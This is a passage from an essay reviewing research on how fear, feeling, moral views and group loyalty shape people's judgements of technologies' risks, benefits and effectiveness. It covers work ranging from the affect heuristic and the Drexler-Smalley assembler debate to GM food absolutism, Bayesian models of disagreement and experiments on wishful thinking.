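| Low risk | Benefit | Rises | Rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Falls | No change | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rises | No change | −0.14 |

The texts about risk had a fairly large effect on judged benefit. Changes in judged benefit differed by 1.75 points between the high-risk and low-risk texts. When the texts were about the quality being rated, the difference between the high and low versions was roughly 2.6 points. The texts about benefit had a much smaller effect on judged risk, with a difference of 0.48 points.

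The affect heuristic's fourth prediction failed. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their ratings of its benefit considerably, but they didn't think it was any riskier. Finucane and colleagues' results show the same exception for two of their three technologies, nuclear power and food preservatives.

### From danger to doubt, but not back

In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that a technology was more dangerous came to think it less beneficial, but people who learned that it was less beneficial didn't come to think it more dangerous. If this holds generally, someone who calls a technology both dangerous and worthless is more likely to have first come to think it dangerous.

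The result doesn't rule out every explanation in which doubt comes first, because people who doubt a technology may object to its risks without rating them any higher. Efendic and colleagues asked how risky the technologies were, but not whether the risks were worth taking, so their low-benefit texts could have made people much less willing to accept nuclear power without changing anyone's risk rating.

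The high-benefit texts lowered judged risk by 0.62 points, but the low-benefit texts did not raise it. Efendic and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People may pay more attention to risks than to missing benefits, or a lack of benefit may not arouse much feeling. People may also know that technologies with little benefit are rarely very dangerous, which could cancel out the effect of the feeling.

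The texts make the second reason plausible. Participants who read the low-benefit text on natural gas learned that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration, which probably upset no one. The high-risk text on nuclear power, however, ended with plutonium that could be used in weapons. A fairer comparison would need a low-benefit text as vivid as the high-risk one.

With consumer products, doubts about benefit did sometimes make people see more risk. King repeated a version of the experiment with a further 150 students and three new products: a power mat, a simple satellite navigation device and vaccine strips. For the first two, students who read that the product had little benefit rated it as riskier, as the affect heuristic predicts. But unlike the risk of a power station, the risk of buying a gadget is largely that it won't work well for its owner. King's example is a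 music player that may be difficult to operate. A buyer who learns that a device has little benefit therefore has good reason to think it a riskier purchase.

### Feeling or inference

None of these experiments shows that a feeling carried the effect from one rating to the other. Efendic and colleagues say so about both their own study and the original. They found statistical evidence that the texts changed the second rating by changing the first, so that people who raised their estimate of the risk were the ones who lowered their estimate of the benefit. But this evidence links two beliefs and doesn't include how people felt.

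The subtraction in the table is one way that danger could lower judged benefit without emotion. The original question was how beneficial a technology is "to US society as a whole", and a sensible person might well consider radioactive waste when answering. Subtraction correctly predicts that news about risk will change judged benefit, and that news of a low benefit won't raise judged risk. It can't explain why the high-benefit texts made people think the technologies were safer. So the affect heuristic and subtraction each account for three of the four results, and people may have done some of both.

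Some of the texts also contained evidence about the attribute they were supposed to leave out. In the high-risk text on nuclear power, people read that the plants are extremely complicated and can fail in ways that nobody can control. A power station that fails doesn't produce electricity, and guarding nuclear waste for thousands of years costs money. A calm reader could lower their estimate of the benefit for these reasons alone.

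Some explanations are based on memory rather than emotion. Someone who has just read about Chernobyl will think of nuclear accidents more easily than of benefits such as lit streets, and may judge by what comes to mind. Efendic and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which changing what people recalled affected their judgements of risk more than changing their feelings did.

In a small experiment, King tried to change people's feelings without giving them any information about risks or benefits, much as Rosenberg had done with hypnosis. Forty-two students evaluated new designs for a tricycle, a dog bowl and a fruit bowl. Some first heard that most students in an earlier study had liked the products, some heard that most had disliked them, and the rest heard neither. Those who heard that others had disliked the products liked them less and rated their risks and benefits about equal. The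 other two groups rated the benefits about four points higher than the risks on an eleven-point scale.

This is better evidence for the role of feeling than the experiments with texts, but other people's dislike is also information. If most students disliked a dog bowl, it may have a fault, such as tipping over.

The evidence on mood is mixed. Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt, and the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit was slightly stronger among those who felt better. The researchers suggest that people in a good mood may rely more on mental shortcuts. They also cite a 2014 study by Västfjäll and others in which a bad mood strengthened the relation, but too few of their own participants were in a bad mood to test this. Mood unrelated to nuclear power is also a poor measure of fear of it.

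In most of these studies, the researchers did not measure fear. The high-risk texts made people expect more harm, which is part of being afraid, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone felt worse. Participants also rated benefit to society rather than effectiveness, so they could rate nuclear power lower because of its waste without doubting that it generates electricity. The texts on nuclear power mostly described the dangers of accidents and waste. Harm that would result from the technology working as intended would be a clearer test of wishful thinking.

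### When the relation disappears

People don't always judge riskier things to be less beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 33 Americans to rate only the risks of the 30 activities and technologies that Fischhoff and his colleagues had used in 1978, and another 42 to rate only the benefits. They told the second group to ignore risks and costs. Across the 30 items, the average risk rating explained only half a percent of the variation in the average benefit rating.

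Participants also rated how much people dread each risk at a gut level, which is closer to fear than a risk rating is. Nuclear power ranked highest for dread and surgery second, yet they scored 58 and 75 for benefit, well above the average of 42 for all the items. Such averages can't show whether the people who dreaded nuclear power most saw less benefit in it than others did, but people in general could dread a technology and still credit it with doing a lot of good.

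The relation can persist even when separate groups rate risk and benefit. In a larger study by Skagerlund and colleagues, about 200 young Swedes rated the risks of 64 activities and about 200 others rated the benefits. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as when one group gave both ratings (−0.85). The researchers took this as a sign that people use the affect heuristic throughout everyday life.

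But their list included taking cocaine, shoplifting, reading and drinking water. Cocaine is more dangerous than reading and probably does people less good, so raters could produce a strong inverse correlation just by rating accurately. The argument that risks and benefits should rise together assumes that society has already banned whatever is dangerous and useless, but this list included some banned activities. Fox-Glassman and Weber's list consisted mostly of things that society has decided to keep, and their instructions discouraged raters from subtracting risks from benefits. Either difference could explain why they found no relation.

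Efendic and colleagues mention another study, by Raue and others in 2019, that did not find the usual relation. Few people had tried self-driving cars, so the researchers asked about feelings towards ordinary driving. People with negative feelings about driving expected both more risk and more benefit from self-driving cars. That makes sense if they would be glad to hand over a task they disliked, even to a car they thought might crash.

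## Moral and group opposition, 2000 to 2022

Around 2000, scientists were arguing about the dangers of a machine that nobody had built and some chemists thought was impossible. In the same years, people objected to embryonic stem cell research and genetically modified food on moral grounds, and psychologists began to test whether moral views and group loyalty can change what people believe about the facts. Moral views and group loyalty are different from fear, but either might make someone doubt that a technology works.

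### Molecular assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "molecular assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to control which chemical reactions took place. He thought they could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Copying was essential because a single assembler, placing a billion atoms a second, would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. Trillions of assemblers could do the job quickly, but they might also keep copying themselves when nobody wanted them to. In the same book, Drexler warned that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth. This harm would depend on the technology working, since assemblers that couldn't copy themselves couldn't overrun anything.

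Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he asked how soon we would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never". Yet he had campaigned for a national nanotechnology research programme, and said that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had started his own work in the field.

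Smalley had two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near where the new bond forms. It would need many fingers, and since the fingers would be made of atoms too, they wouldn't all fit. The atoms being moved would also tend to bond to the fingers and stay attached.

Drexler replied in an open letter that his assemblers had no such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the letter and the exchange that followed. Drexler compared his devices to enzymes and to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing working in water could make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, presented Smalley's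 answer as a concession that assemblers could use something like enzymes, though Smalley had brought up enzymes to show how little such a machine could make. Drexler then replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry, controlled setting, where keeping the wrong molecules apart would make unwanted reactions rare.

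In his last and best chemical objection, Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said they would usually react in the wrong way. Many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and he thought only something like an enzyme, a large group of atoms wrapped around the reacting molecules, could guide them. Drexler answered that engineers could choose the reactions that do work under mechanical control, but Smalley expected there to be very few. Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with almost no water. But neither man had an experiment that could show how many reactions an assembler could manage, and a chemist could share Smalley's doubts without wanting Drexler to fail.

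Drexler thought Smalley did have a motive. He wrote that Smalley apparently feared current research would lose its funding if people talked about long-term dangers, and was trying to calm the public "through false claims of impossibility". Smalley gave this some support at the end of the exchange. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the writers assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help show the children that no such monster would exist.

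The New Atlantis (2004) saw Smalley's mention of frightened children as an emotional appeal from a man who had given up on scientific reasoning. The children's fear had no bearing on whether assemblers could work. But Smalley mentioned it after several paragraphs of chemistry, and a person who sincerely believes that a danger is imaginary has a good reason to tell frightened children so. The chemical objections were also older than the public alarm. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the danger famous with an essay in Wired in April 2000, but an interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had named "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" as the obstacles to assemblers in November 1997. Worry about Joy's readers can't have produced the argument, though it might have made Smalley surer of it, or readier to write "never" where "probably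 not" would have been safer.

If Drexler was right about the motive, Smalley was afraid that other people's fear would damage his field, and so had a reason to deny the power of one technology in order to protect another. That would differ from the motives discussed so far, because he would not have been comforting himself about a machine he dreaded. Drexler had a stake too, because his reputation depended on assemblers being possible. Drexler and the students, who did fear the machines, thought they would work.

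In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called for basic experiments to explore Drexler's ideas. The New Atlantis later reported that no federal money had gone to them.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Most Americans in the 2000s knew little about nanotechnology, but in opinion polls the few who said they knew a lot were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that as people learned more about nanotechnology, they would come to accept it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in a 2009 experiment with 1,850 people, described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. Some participants read balanced information about the possible risks and benefits, and others read none.

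The researchers had also measured participants' cultural values. Hierarchical individualists are comfortable with differences in rank and want individuals to look after themselves, while egalitarians want more equality and think that society should look after its members. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists who read the information were more inclined to think that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and egalitarians who read it were more inclined to think the opposite.

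Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) also explains why the polls were misleading. People familiar with nanotechnology already tended to be hierarchical and individualistic. Their values probably led them both to read about new technologies and to like what they read, so teaching egalitarians the same facts might not have the same effect.

This is evidence that even unslanted information can widen a disagreement about a technology. It fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, but distrust of large companies among the egalitarians could also explain it. The two groups may also have agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgment depends partly on who gets the benefits and who bears the risks, which egalitarians will care about more than individualists do. Kahan's participants also did not rate the technology's effectiveness.

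### Moral coherence

In May 2015 Nebraska's legislators overrode Governor Pete Ricketts's veto and abolished the death penalty. Supporters of abolition had argued that executions were immoral and didn't deter crime. Ricketts thought the death penalty was consistent with his Catholic faith and made the public safer. Nobody in the dispute seemed to think that the death penalty was immoral but effective, or moral but ineffective. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto use the dispute to introduce moral coherence, a process in which people adjust their beliefs about an act's results to match their judgement of its morality. They regard it as related to dissonance theory.

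The main evidence comes from *What Dilemma?* (2013), in which Liu and Ditto asked over 1,500 people about four controversial subjects: the death penalty, harsh interrogation of prisoners, teaching high school students about condoms, and research on embryonic stem cells. Only the stem cell research is a technology. Scientists take cells from very early human embryos, usually destroying the embryos, in the hope of growing tissue to treat disease. An opponent may object to the destruction without expecting the research to hurt anyone else.

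Participants first judged how right or wrong each practice was, regardless of its results. Then they answered factual questions, such as how well the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four subjects, the more immoral people thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more harms they expected from it. This link was strongest among people with strong moral convictions. Few participants saw any of these subjects as a dilemma in which doing what was right meant giving up something good.

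The footbridge dilemma, an invented case, produced a similar result. In it, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Participants who thought it immoral to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley. This is very close to doubting that a technology works, because whether a body can stop a trolley is a question of physics. The case involved no company to distrust, no party line to follow and no threat to the participants' own safety.

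One objection to all of these findings is that people may base their moral judgements on consequences. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters no one and kills innocent people has strong reason to call it wrong. Researchers ask for a judgement "whatever the results" to prevent this, but people may not be able to set results aside when asked.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment. They measured participants' moral and factual beliefs about the death penalty, then gave each person an essay arguing either that executions are wrong in themselves or that they are right in themselves. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, mistaken convictions or any other drawback or benefit. They then measured the same beliefs again.

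The essays changed people's moral views in the intended direction and also changed their factual beliefs. Readers of the essay against executions came to think that the death penalty prevented less crime and that innocent people were more likely to die. Readers of the essay for executions moved the other way. The essays left out consequences, so if people only reasoned from consequences to morality, their beliefs about deterrence should not have changed. The researchers assigned the essays, so people who already doubted deterrence could not have produced the result by choosing the essay they agreed with.

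This is stronger evidence than Rosenberg's hypnosis experiment because people read essays in ordinary life. It is also more directly about effectiveness than the studies of risk and benefit, because deterring crime is one purpose of the death penalty.

But readers could have changed their minds about deterrence without wanting a coherent view. Most people have heard the usual arguments about the death penalty, and an essay calling it wrong may have reminded them of news reports about innocent men on death row. They might also have assumed that an author who writes so firmly against the death penalty knows that it doesn't deter crime. Similar inferences complicated the experiments on nuclear power.

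People can also change their minds easily about whether the death penalty works, because the evidence is weak. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that decades of studies couldn't show whether executions raise the murder rate, lower it or make no difference. When the evidence is that weak, a small influence can change a belief a lot. Stem cell research was similarly uncertain in the 2000s. Nobody could know which treatments would come of it, and opponents could point out that bone marrow transplants, which use adult stem cells, were already saving lives. A moral objection to satnavs would have much less influence on someone whose satnav had just directed them to the right address. Liu and Ditto didn't test their essays on either kind of technology, and the essays were about right and wrong, so they can't show what fear would have done.

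### Values and party loyalty

Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested the effect of moral values without giving people any arguments. In January 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans on migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. The survey included one factual statement and one value statement on each subject. For animal welfare, participants estimated how likely it was that animals feel less pain than humans do, then said how far they agreed that it is wrong to eat animals.

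One group gave only their factual beliefs. Another answered the value questions first, which brought their values to mind. The two groups' average factual beliefs were almost identical, so the experiment seemed to show no effect.

The researchers had planned in advance to look at people on the political left and right separately. After answering the value questions, people on each side moved closer to the average belief of the party they preferred. For example, if people on the left thought a statement 55% likely to be true and people on the right thought it 45% likely, a shift to 60% and 40% would double the gap but leave the average at 50%. In the study, the gap was nearly twice as large as in the group that hadn't answered the value questions.

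Learning that fish feel pain may rationally lead someone to stop eating them, but thinking about whether eating fish is wrong provides no new evidence about a fish's nerves. Participants received no essay, so they couldn't have been guessing at what an author knew. They may still have been recalling arguments they had heard from their own side, because being asked about values also reminds people where their party stands. That would make this more of a group effect than a moral one. It could also be expressive responding, with people giving the loyal answer once the survey had started to feel political.

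Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto combine the two influences in *What is right is right*. They argue that people first see an issue in moral terms, then build factual justifications for their moral view, and then reinforce those justifications among others who share it. On this account, a person can adopt a doubt about a technology from friends without having had a motive to invent it.

Barron and colleagues also tested whether a financial motive would change people's beliefs. Before asking for their beliefs, they told some participants that they would have the chance to donate to charities working on the same six subjects. Participants could have justified keeping the money by deciding, for example, that animals hardly suffer, but they didn't. Their beliefs also stayed the same when they expected a stranger to see their answers before deciding whether to donate. The researchers suggest that deep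 values are a stronger motive than money, though the stakes were small, as they were in Logg and colleagues' airline experiment.

### Moral grounds for belief

Kunda assumed that people want to think of themselves as objective, so they hide their motives from themselves. They may feel less need to hide them on moral questions. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo asked people what others ought to believe when the evidence conflicts with a moral duty. For example, the evidence might suggest that a friend has committed a crime, while loyalty requires believing that the friend is innocent. Across three studies, participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence didn't support.

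They did this by demanding less evidence for a belief that seemed morally good than for one that seemed morally risky, and sometimes by counting a belief's moral value as a reason to hold it.

The first of these resembles a sensible rule about action. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a diagnostic program, and relying on a bad program would do four times as much harm as relying on a good one would do good. If *p* is the chance that the program is good, using it is worthwhile only if *p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.8. A doctor who puts the chance at 0.7 should refuse to use the program, even though she thinks it is probably good. She would be mistaken only if she told her colleagues, or herself, that it probably didn't work.

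An opponent of a technology could make the same mistake without feeling that he is cheating. If he thinks that believing a machine works helps a ruthless company sell it, he may feel obliged to demand better evidence, and may be proud of his doubt. Enthusiasts can feel a duty to accept weaker evidence, for example for a treatment that patients are counting on. However, Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants were judging everyday situations, and nobody knows how many people would also think it acceptable to let moral concerns affect their beliefs about machines.

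### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

People who think a technology is wrong regardless of its results have no need to doubt that it works. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, looked for such people by surveying Americans in the summer of 2013. They asked participants whether they opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Researchers later asked similar questions about AI.

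Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opposed, and 71% of those opponents wanted a ban whatever the benefits. Scott and colleagues called this last group absolutists. Participants also imagined someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9.

| Group | Number of people | Average disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 288 | 2.62 |
| Opponents who would consider risks and benefits | 149 | 4.42 |
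| Absolute opponents | 366 | 5.48 |

More recent surveys have found even higher proportions. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) report that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents say they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits.

Hardly any absolute opponents of genetically modified food seem to accept that it has benefits, although they could consistently believe that modified rice will save children's sight and that growing it is still wrong. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned the food while admitting its benefits and couldn't find one. They add that the absolutists in the survey, who said that benefits were irrelevant to them, also tended to see the food as harmful and lacking in benefits.

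Gray and Schein conclude that these people aren't absolutists. They compare the survey question with asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, but mainly because they can't imagine it having benefits, and they object because it harms children. Royzman and colleagues similarly argue, in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2020), that most opponents reject the food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value. If so, doubt is one reason for their opposition, and good evidence that the food is safe and useful should reduce that opposition.

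Scott and her co-authors replied that absolutists are people who refuse to trade a value for something else, and that they can also believe violating it does harm. Both sides find that the link between seeing the food as risky and wanting to restrict it was stronger among absolutists than among other participants. Gray and Schein put the link at 0.56 for absolutists and 0.41 for the others, where 0 would mean no link, and conclude that absolutists care about harm as much as anybody. Their critics see the stronger link as moral coherence, since the people with the firmest moral objection would most want the facts to agree with it. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the moral objection or the belief about risk came first.

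Beliefs about benefits are more informative here, because Scott and colleagues asked about them separately from risks. One item was about increasing crop yields, which is largely a matter of whether the technology works. After the researchers controlled for perceived risk, disgust and trust in institutions, the benefits people expected made no detectable difference to the restrictions they wanted. For the sample as a whole, doubt about benefits seems to accompany opposition but contribute little to it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people oppose the food partly because they think it is of little use.

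In a pilot study of 355 people recruited online, Scott and colleagues tried to persuade some of them with ten arguments for genetically modified food, two of which described large benefits to the world's poor. This group rated the arguments before answering the questions about absolutism, while the others answered the questions first. In the group that had already read the arguments, 29% were absolutists, against 35% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was so small that it might well have missed a real fall of ten percentage points.

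The absolutists rated even the best arguments as unpersuasive, but they may still have believed the claims in them. A person can accept that modified rice would prevent blindness and still find this a poor reason to allow it.

Public campaigns include claims that the technology fails. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) write in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* that opponents argue modified crops serve only the interests of large companies and haven't delivered what their supporters promised on hunger and nutrition. The best-known example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. In 2001 Greenpeace, which opposes releasing any genetically engineered crop, calculated that an adult would need to eat about nine kilograms of the cooked rice a day to get enough of the vitamin.

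Greenpeace's point was fair, because the first version of golden rice contained very little of the vitamin A precursor, although the calculation assumed that people would get no vitamin A from anything else. In 2005 researchers announced a version with up to 23 times as much. Greenpeace continued to oppose golden rice, which was consistent because its objection had never depended on the dose. It had probably used the figure of nine kilograms because having to eat that much rice could seem unreasonable even to newspaper readers who did not object to genetic modification.

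## Tests of whether fear causes the doubt, 2016 to 2024

People on opposite sides of a dispute like the one over golden rice often interpret the same result differently. Each side tends to think the other is fooling itself, but people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without wanting any particular answer. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that this possibility weakens much of the best-known evidence for motivated reasoning.

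### Disagreement without bias

Suppose two people are wondering whether a new translation program works. She gives it a 30% chance and he gives it 70%. Both then read about a trial result that is twice as likely if the program works as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, each of them multiplies their odds by two:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the program works ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't)

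Her odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a chance of about 46%. His rise from 7:3 to 14:3, or about 82%. They began 40 points apart and are still 36 points apart, though neither has made a mistake. Four more independent results of the same strength would bring them closer together, with her at 93% and him at 99%.

The same news can move their estimates further apart if she distrusts the source. Suppose the company ran the trial itself. An honest company would report success 80% of the time if the program works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, while a dishonest one would always report success. He is sure the company is honest, so he moves to 82% as before. She thinks it is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, so for her the chance of a reported success is 90% if the program works and 70% if it doesn't. The report is therefore weak evidence for her, and she moves only from 30% to about 36%.

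Her suspicion that the company is dishonest also rises, from 50% to 66%, because a dishonest company was more likely to report a success. Someone who started out equally suspicious but gave the program a 70% chance of working would end at 60%. So a person who expects a technology to fail has some reason to think worse of a company that reports success, though to an observer this looks much like making excuses. The egalitarians and individualists whose views moved apart after reading the same text about nanotechnology may have been reasoning this way.

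### Attempts to isolate the motive

In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the evidence from research on American opinion about climate change fitted two explanations equally well. People might be rejecting facts they disliked, or they might want the truth but differ over which sources to believe.

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), Dan Kahan set out an experimental design for telling motivated reasoning from an honest use of Bayes' rule. The researcher gives people the same evidence, changes what it implies for their political group, and checks whether they weigh it differently. In a 2011 experiment of this type, Kahan and others described a scientist with excellent credentials and varied only the scientist's opinion on climate change. People were more willing to call the scientist an expert when that opinion matched their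 own side's.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that designs like this change two things at once. Changing the scientist's opinion changes how well it fits both what participants want to be true and what they already believed. Evidence can be congenial because it matches either one, and the woman in the example judged the company more harshly only because of her earlier belief.

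Andrew Little, a political scientist, stated the objection mathematically in 2025. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that someone who is confident of a claim because they want it to be true will respond to new evidence much like someone who is confident because of evidence they have already seen. Even a researcher who knows what a person believed before and after reading a report can't tell whether the change was rational without knowing how strong the person thought the report was.

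This objection doesn't show that people are unbiased. In the example, the woman started with a 30% estimate and a suspicion of the company, and fear could have produced both. Little himself makes a similar point in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. People who want to think well of a politician may also change their opinion of the newspapers that report on him, since the two beliefs depend on each other. A frightened translator could therefore follow Bayes' rule even if she came to distrust the company because she wished its technology didn't work. To find the motive, a researcher would have to look at how her distrust began.

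Little and Nunnari describe how the economist Michael Thaler got round the problem of earlier beliefs. To apply his method to the translation program, a researcher would ask a participant for a figure, say 60%, that she thinks the program's true accuracy is equally likely to be above or below. She would then get a message that the true accuracy is higher, from a source that may or may not be reliable. Since she thought higher and lower equally likely, the message gives her no reason to trust or distrust the source. If she trusts it more when the message is welcome, her earlier belief can't be the reason. Thaler's participants did trust welcome messages more on political subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. Little and Nunnari caution that people rarely get information in this form in ordinary life.

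Little and Nunnari used another property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, just as multiplying odds by two and then three gives the same result as three and then two. They took real American ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, and showed participants endorsements and reasons in random order. If people dismiss reasons that count against their party's position, an endorsement should influence them more when they see it first, but it didn't. Participants did find reasons more persuasive when they already agreed with them, which earlier researchers had often taken as a sign of motivated reasoning.

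In a further experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly chose which side each participant would have to argue. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue for a proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side before reading. This is good evidence that the wish to win affects people's judgment, and the experiment didn't involve fear. Someone who joins a campaign against a machine and then reads the trials may well end up more doubtful than someone who reads them before joining.

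Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also tested whether people who think carefully are better at defending their side, as Kahan had suggested. In *Bayesian or biased?*, they gave Americans imperfect clues about the answers to political questions and calculated what an unbiased person should conclude from them. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection finished closer to the unbiased answer, so careful thinking didn't make political bias worse in this study.

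### Answers that people don't believe

Surveys have a different weakness, because people don't always believe the answers they give. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at that inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which crowd was larger. The 2009 crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Most of that 15% had probably recognised the pictures and were showing support for the president, a behaviour known as expressive responding.

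Researchers can test whether people believe the answers they give by paying them for correct ones. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Suppose opponents of a translation program say that it gets 30% of sentences right and supporters say 80%. If payments move the answers to 50% and 65%, the gap falls from 50 points to 15, and much of the original disagreement probably didn't reflect what people believed.

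Payment can also make people think harder, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that they were insincere before. Payment also doesn't explain the 15 points that remain, which might come from motivated reasoning or from honest differences in what people knew. In studies of technology, a participant who thinks the researchers are too impressed by the program may give the answer that earns the money while still believing another. Payment works best when everybody accepts how the answer is decided, such as by an independent translator's count of errors. It doesn't work for a forecast about 2040, because nobody can settle the answer in time to pay.

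### A decisive test

To show that fear causes doubt, a researcher must decide at random who has something to fear, so that frightened participants don't differ from calm ones in their politics, knowledge or trust. The two groups must also start with the same beliefs about the technology, on average, and see the same evidence. Random assignment should balance those beliefs in a large sample, and the researcher can check by asking for estimates beforehand. Participants should also earn more if they are accurate. In a 2024 conference paper, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars of politics now mostly agree that a researcher has to manipulate the motive, but argues that nobody has done so cleanly.

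A test on translators might use a new program that an agency is considering. All the translators read the same sample pages and predict the program's score on an independent test, with a bonus for a close guess. Before they answer, half learn that the agency will use the program for their own language if it passes, and the other half learn that it will use the program only for a language they don't work in. If the threatened half predict lower scores, the threat has caused the doubt. Because a threat can cause anger and suspicion as well as fear, the researcher would also need to ask how anxious the translators felt and whether they had come to distrust the agency. The translators would also have to know that their predictions couldn't affect the agency's decision, or they might give low ones to try to save their jobs.

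Few agencies would randomly choose whose work to put at risk. Logg and colleagues' airline experiment met most of these requirements, but its participants could lose only a small bonus, and the researchers weren't trying to frighten anyone.

### Electric shocks and wishful thinking

The closest test so far used real threats but no technology. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people came one at a time to a laboratory in Amsterdam and wore a wrist device that could give a mild electric shock. Each person set the shock's strength at a level they rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale.

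A striped pattern then appeared on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant danger, and in others a right tilt did. A shock followed one in three dangerous patterns, at some point in the next eight seconds, but never followed a safe one. The participant's answer did not affect the shocks, and accurate answers could earn a prize, so it made sense to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

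Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who wants to believe no shock is coming will tend to see the safe tilt, and so will make more mistakes on dangerous patterns and fewer on safe ones. In three further experiments, online participants risked losing money rather than getting a shock.

| Threat | Task | People | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
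|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Loss of money | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Loss of money | Judge which way a series of eight patterns mostly tilted | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Loss of money | Judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 407 | 8.5 points |

On average, participants in these four experiments were right about 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones, a gap of 8.3 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance.

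Distraction doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns. It should have lowered accuracy on both, but people did better on safe patterns than in rounds with no possible loss, and worse on dangerous ones. In the experiments with money, the gap was the same 8.3 points among the 81% who correctly said afterwards what had determined their losses, so it didn't depend on people believing that reporting a safe pattern would prevent a loss.

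Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost. Their model gives the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, as

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

where *σ* is how much the person suffers from dread, *q* is the chance that a dangerous pattern leads to a shock, *Z* is how bad the shock is, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. The last term, *λ*, is how hard it is to deceive oneself, and it goes up as the evidence becomes clearer. So wishful thinking should increase with a worse threat and decrease with clearer evidence or a bigger prize.

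The prediction about clear evidence was right in all four experiments. In the experiment with shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest.

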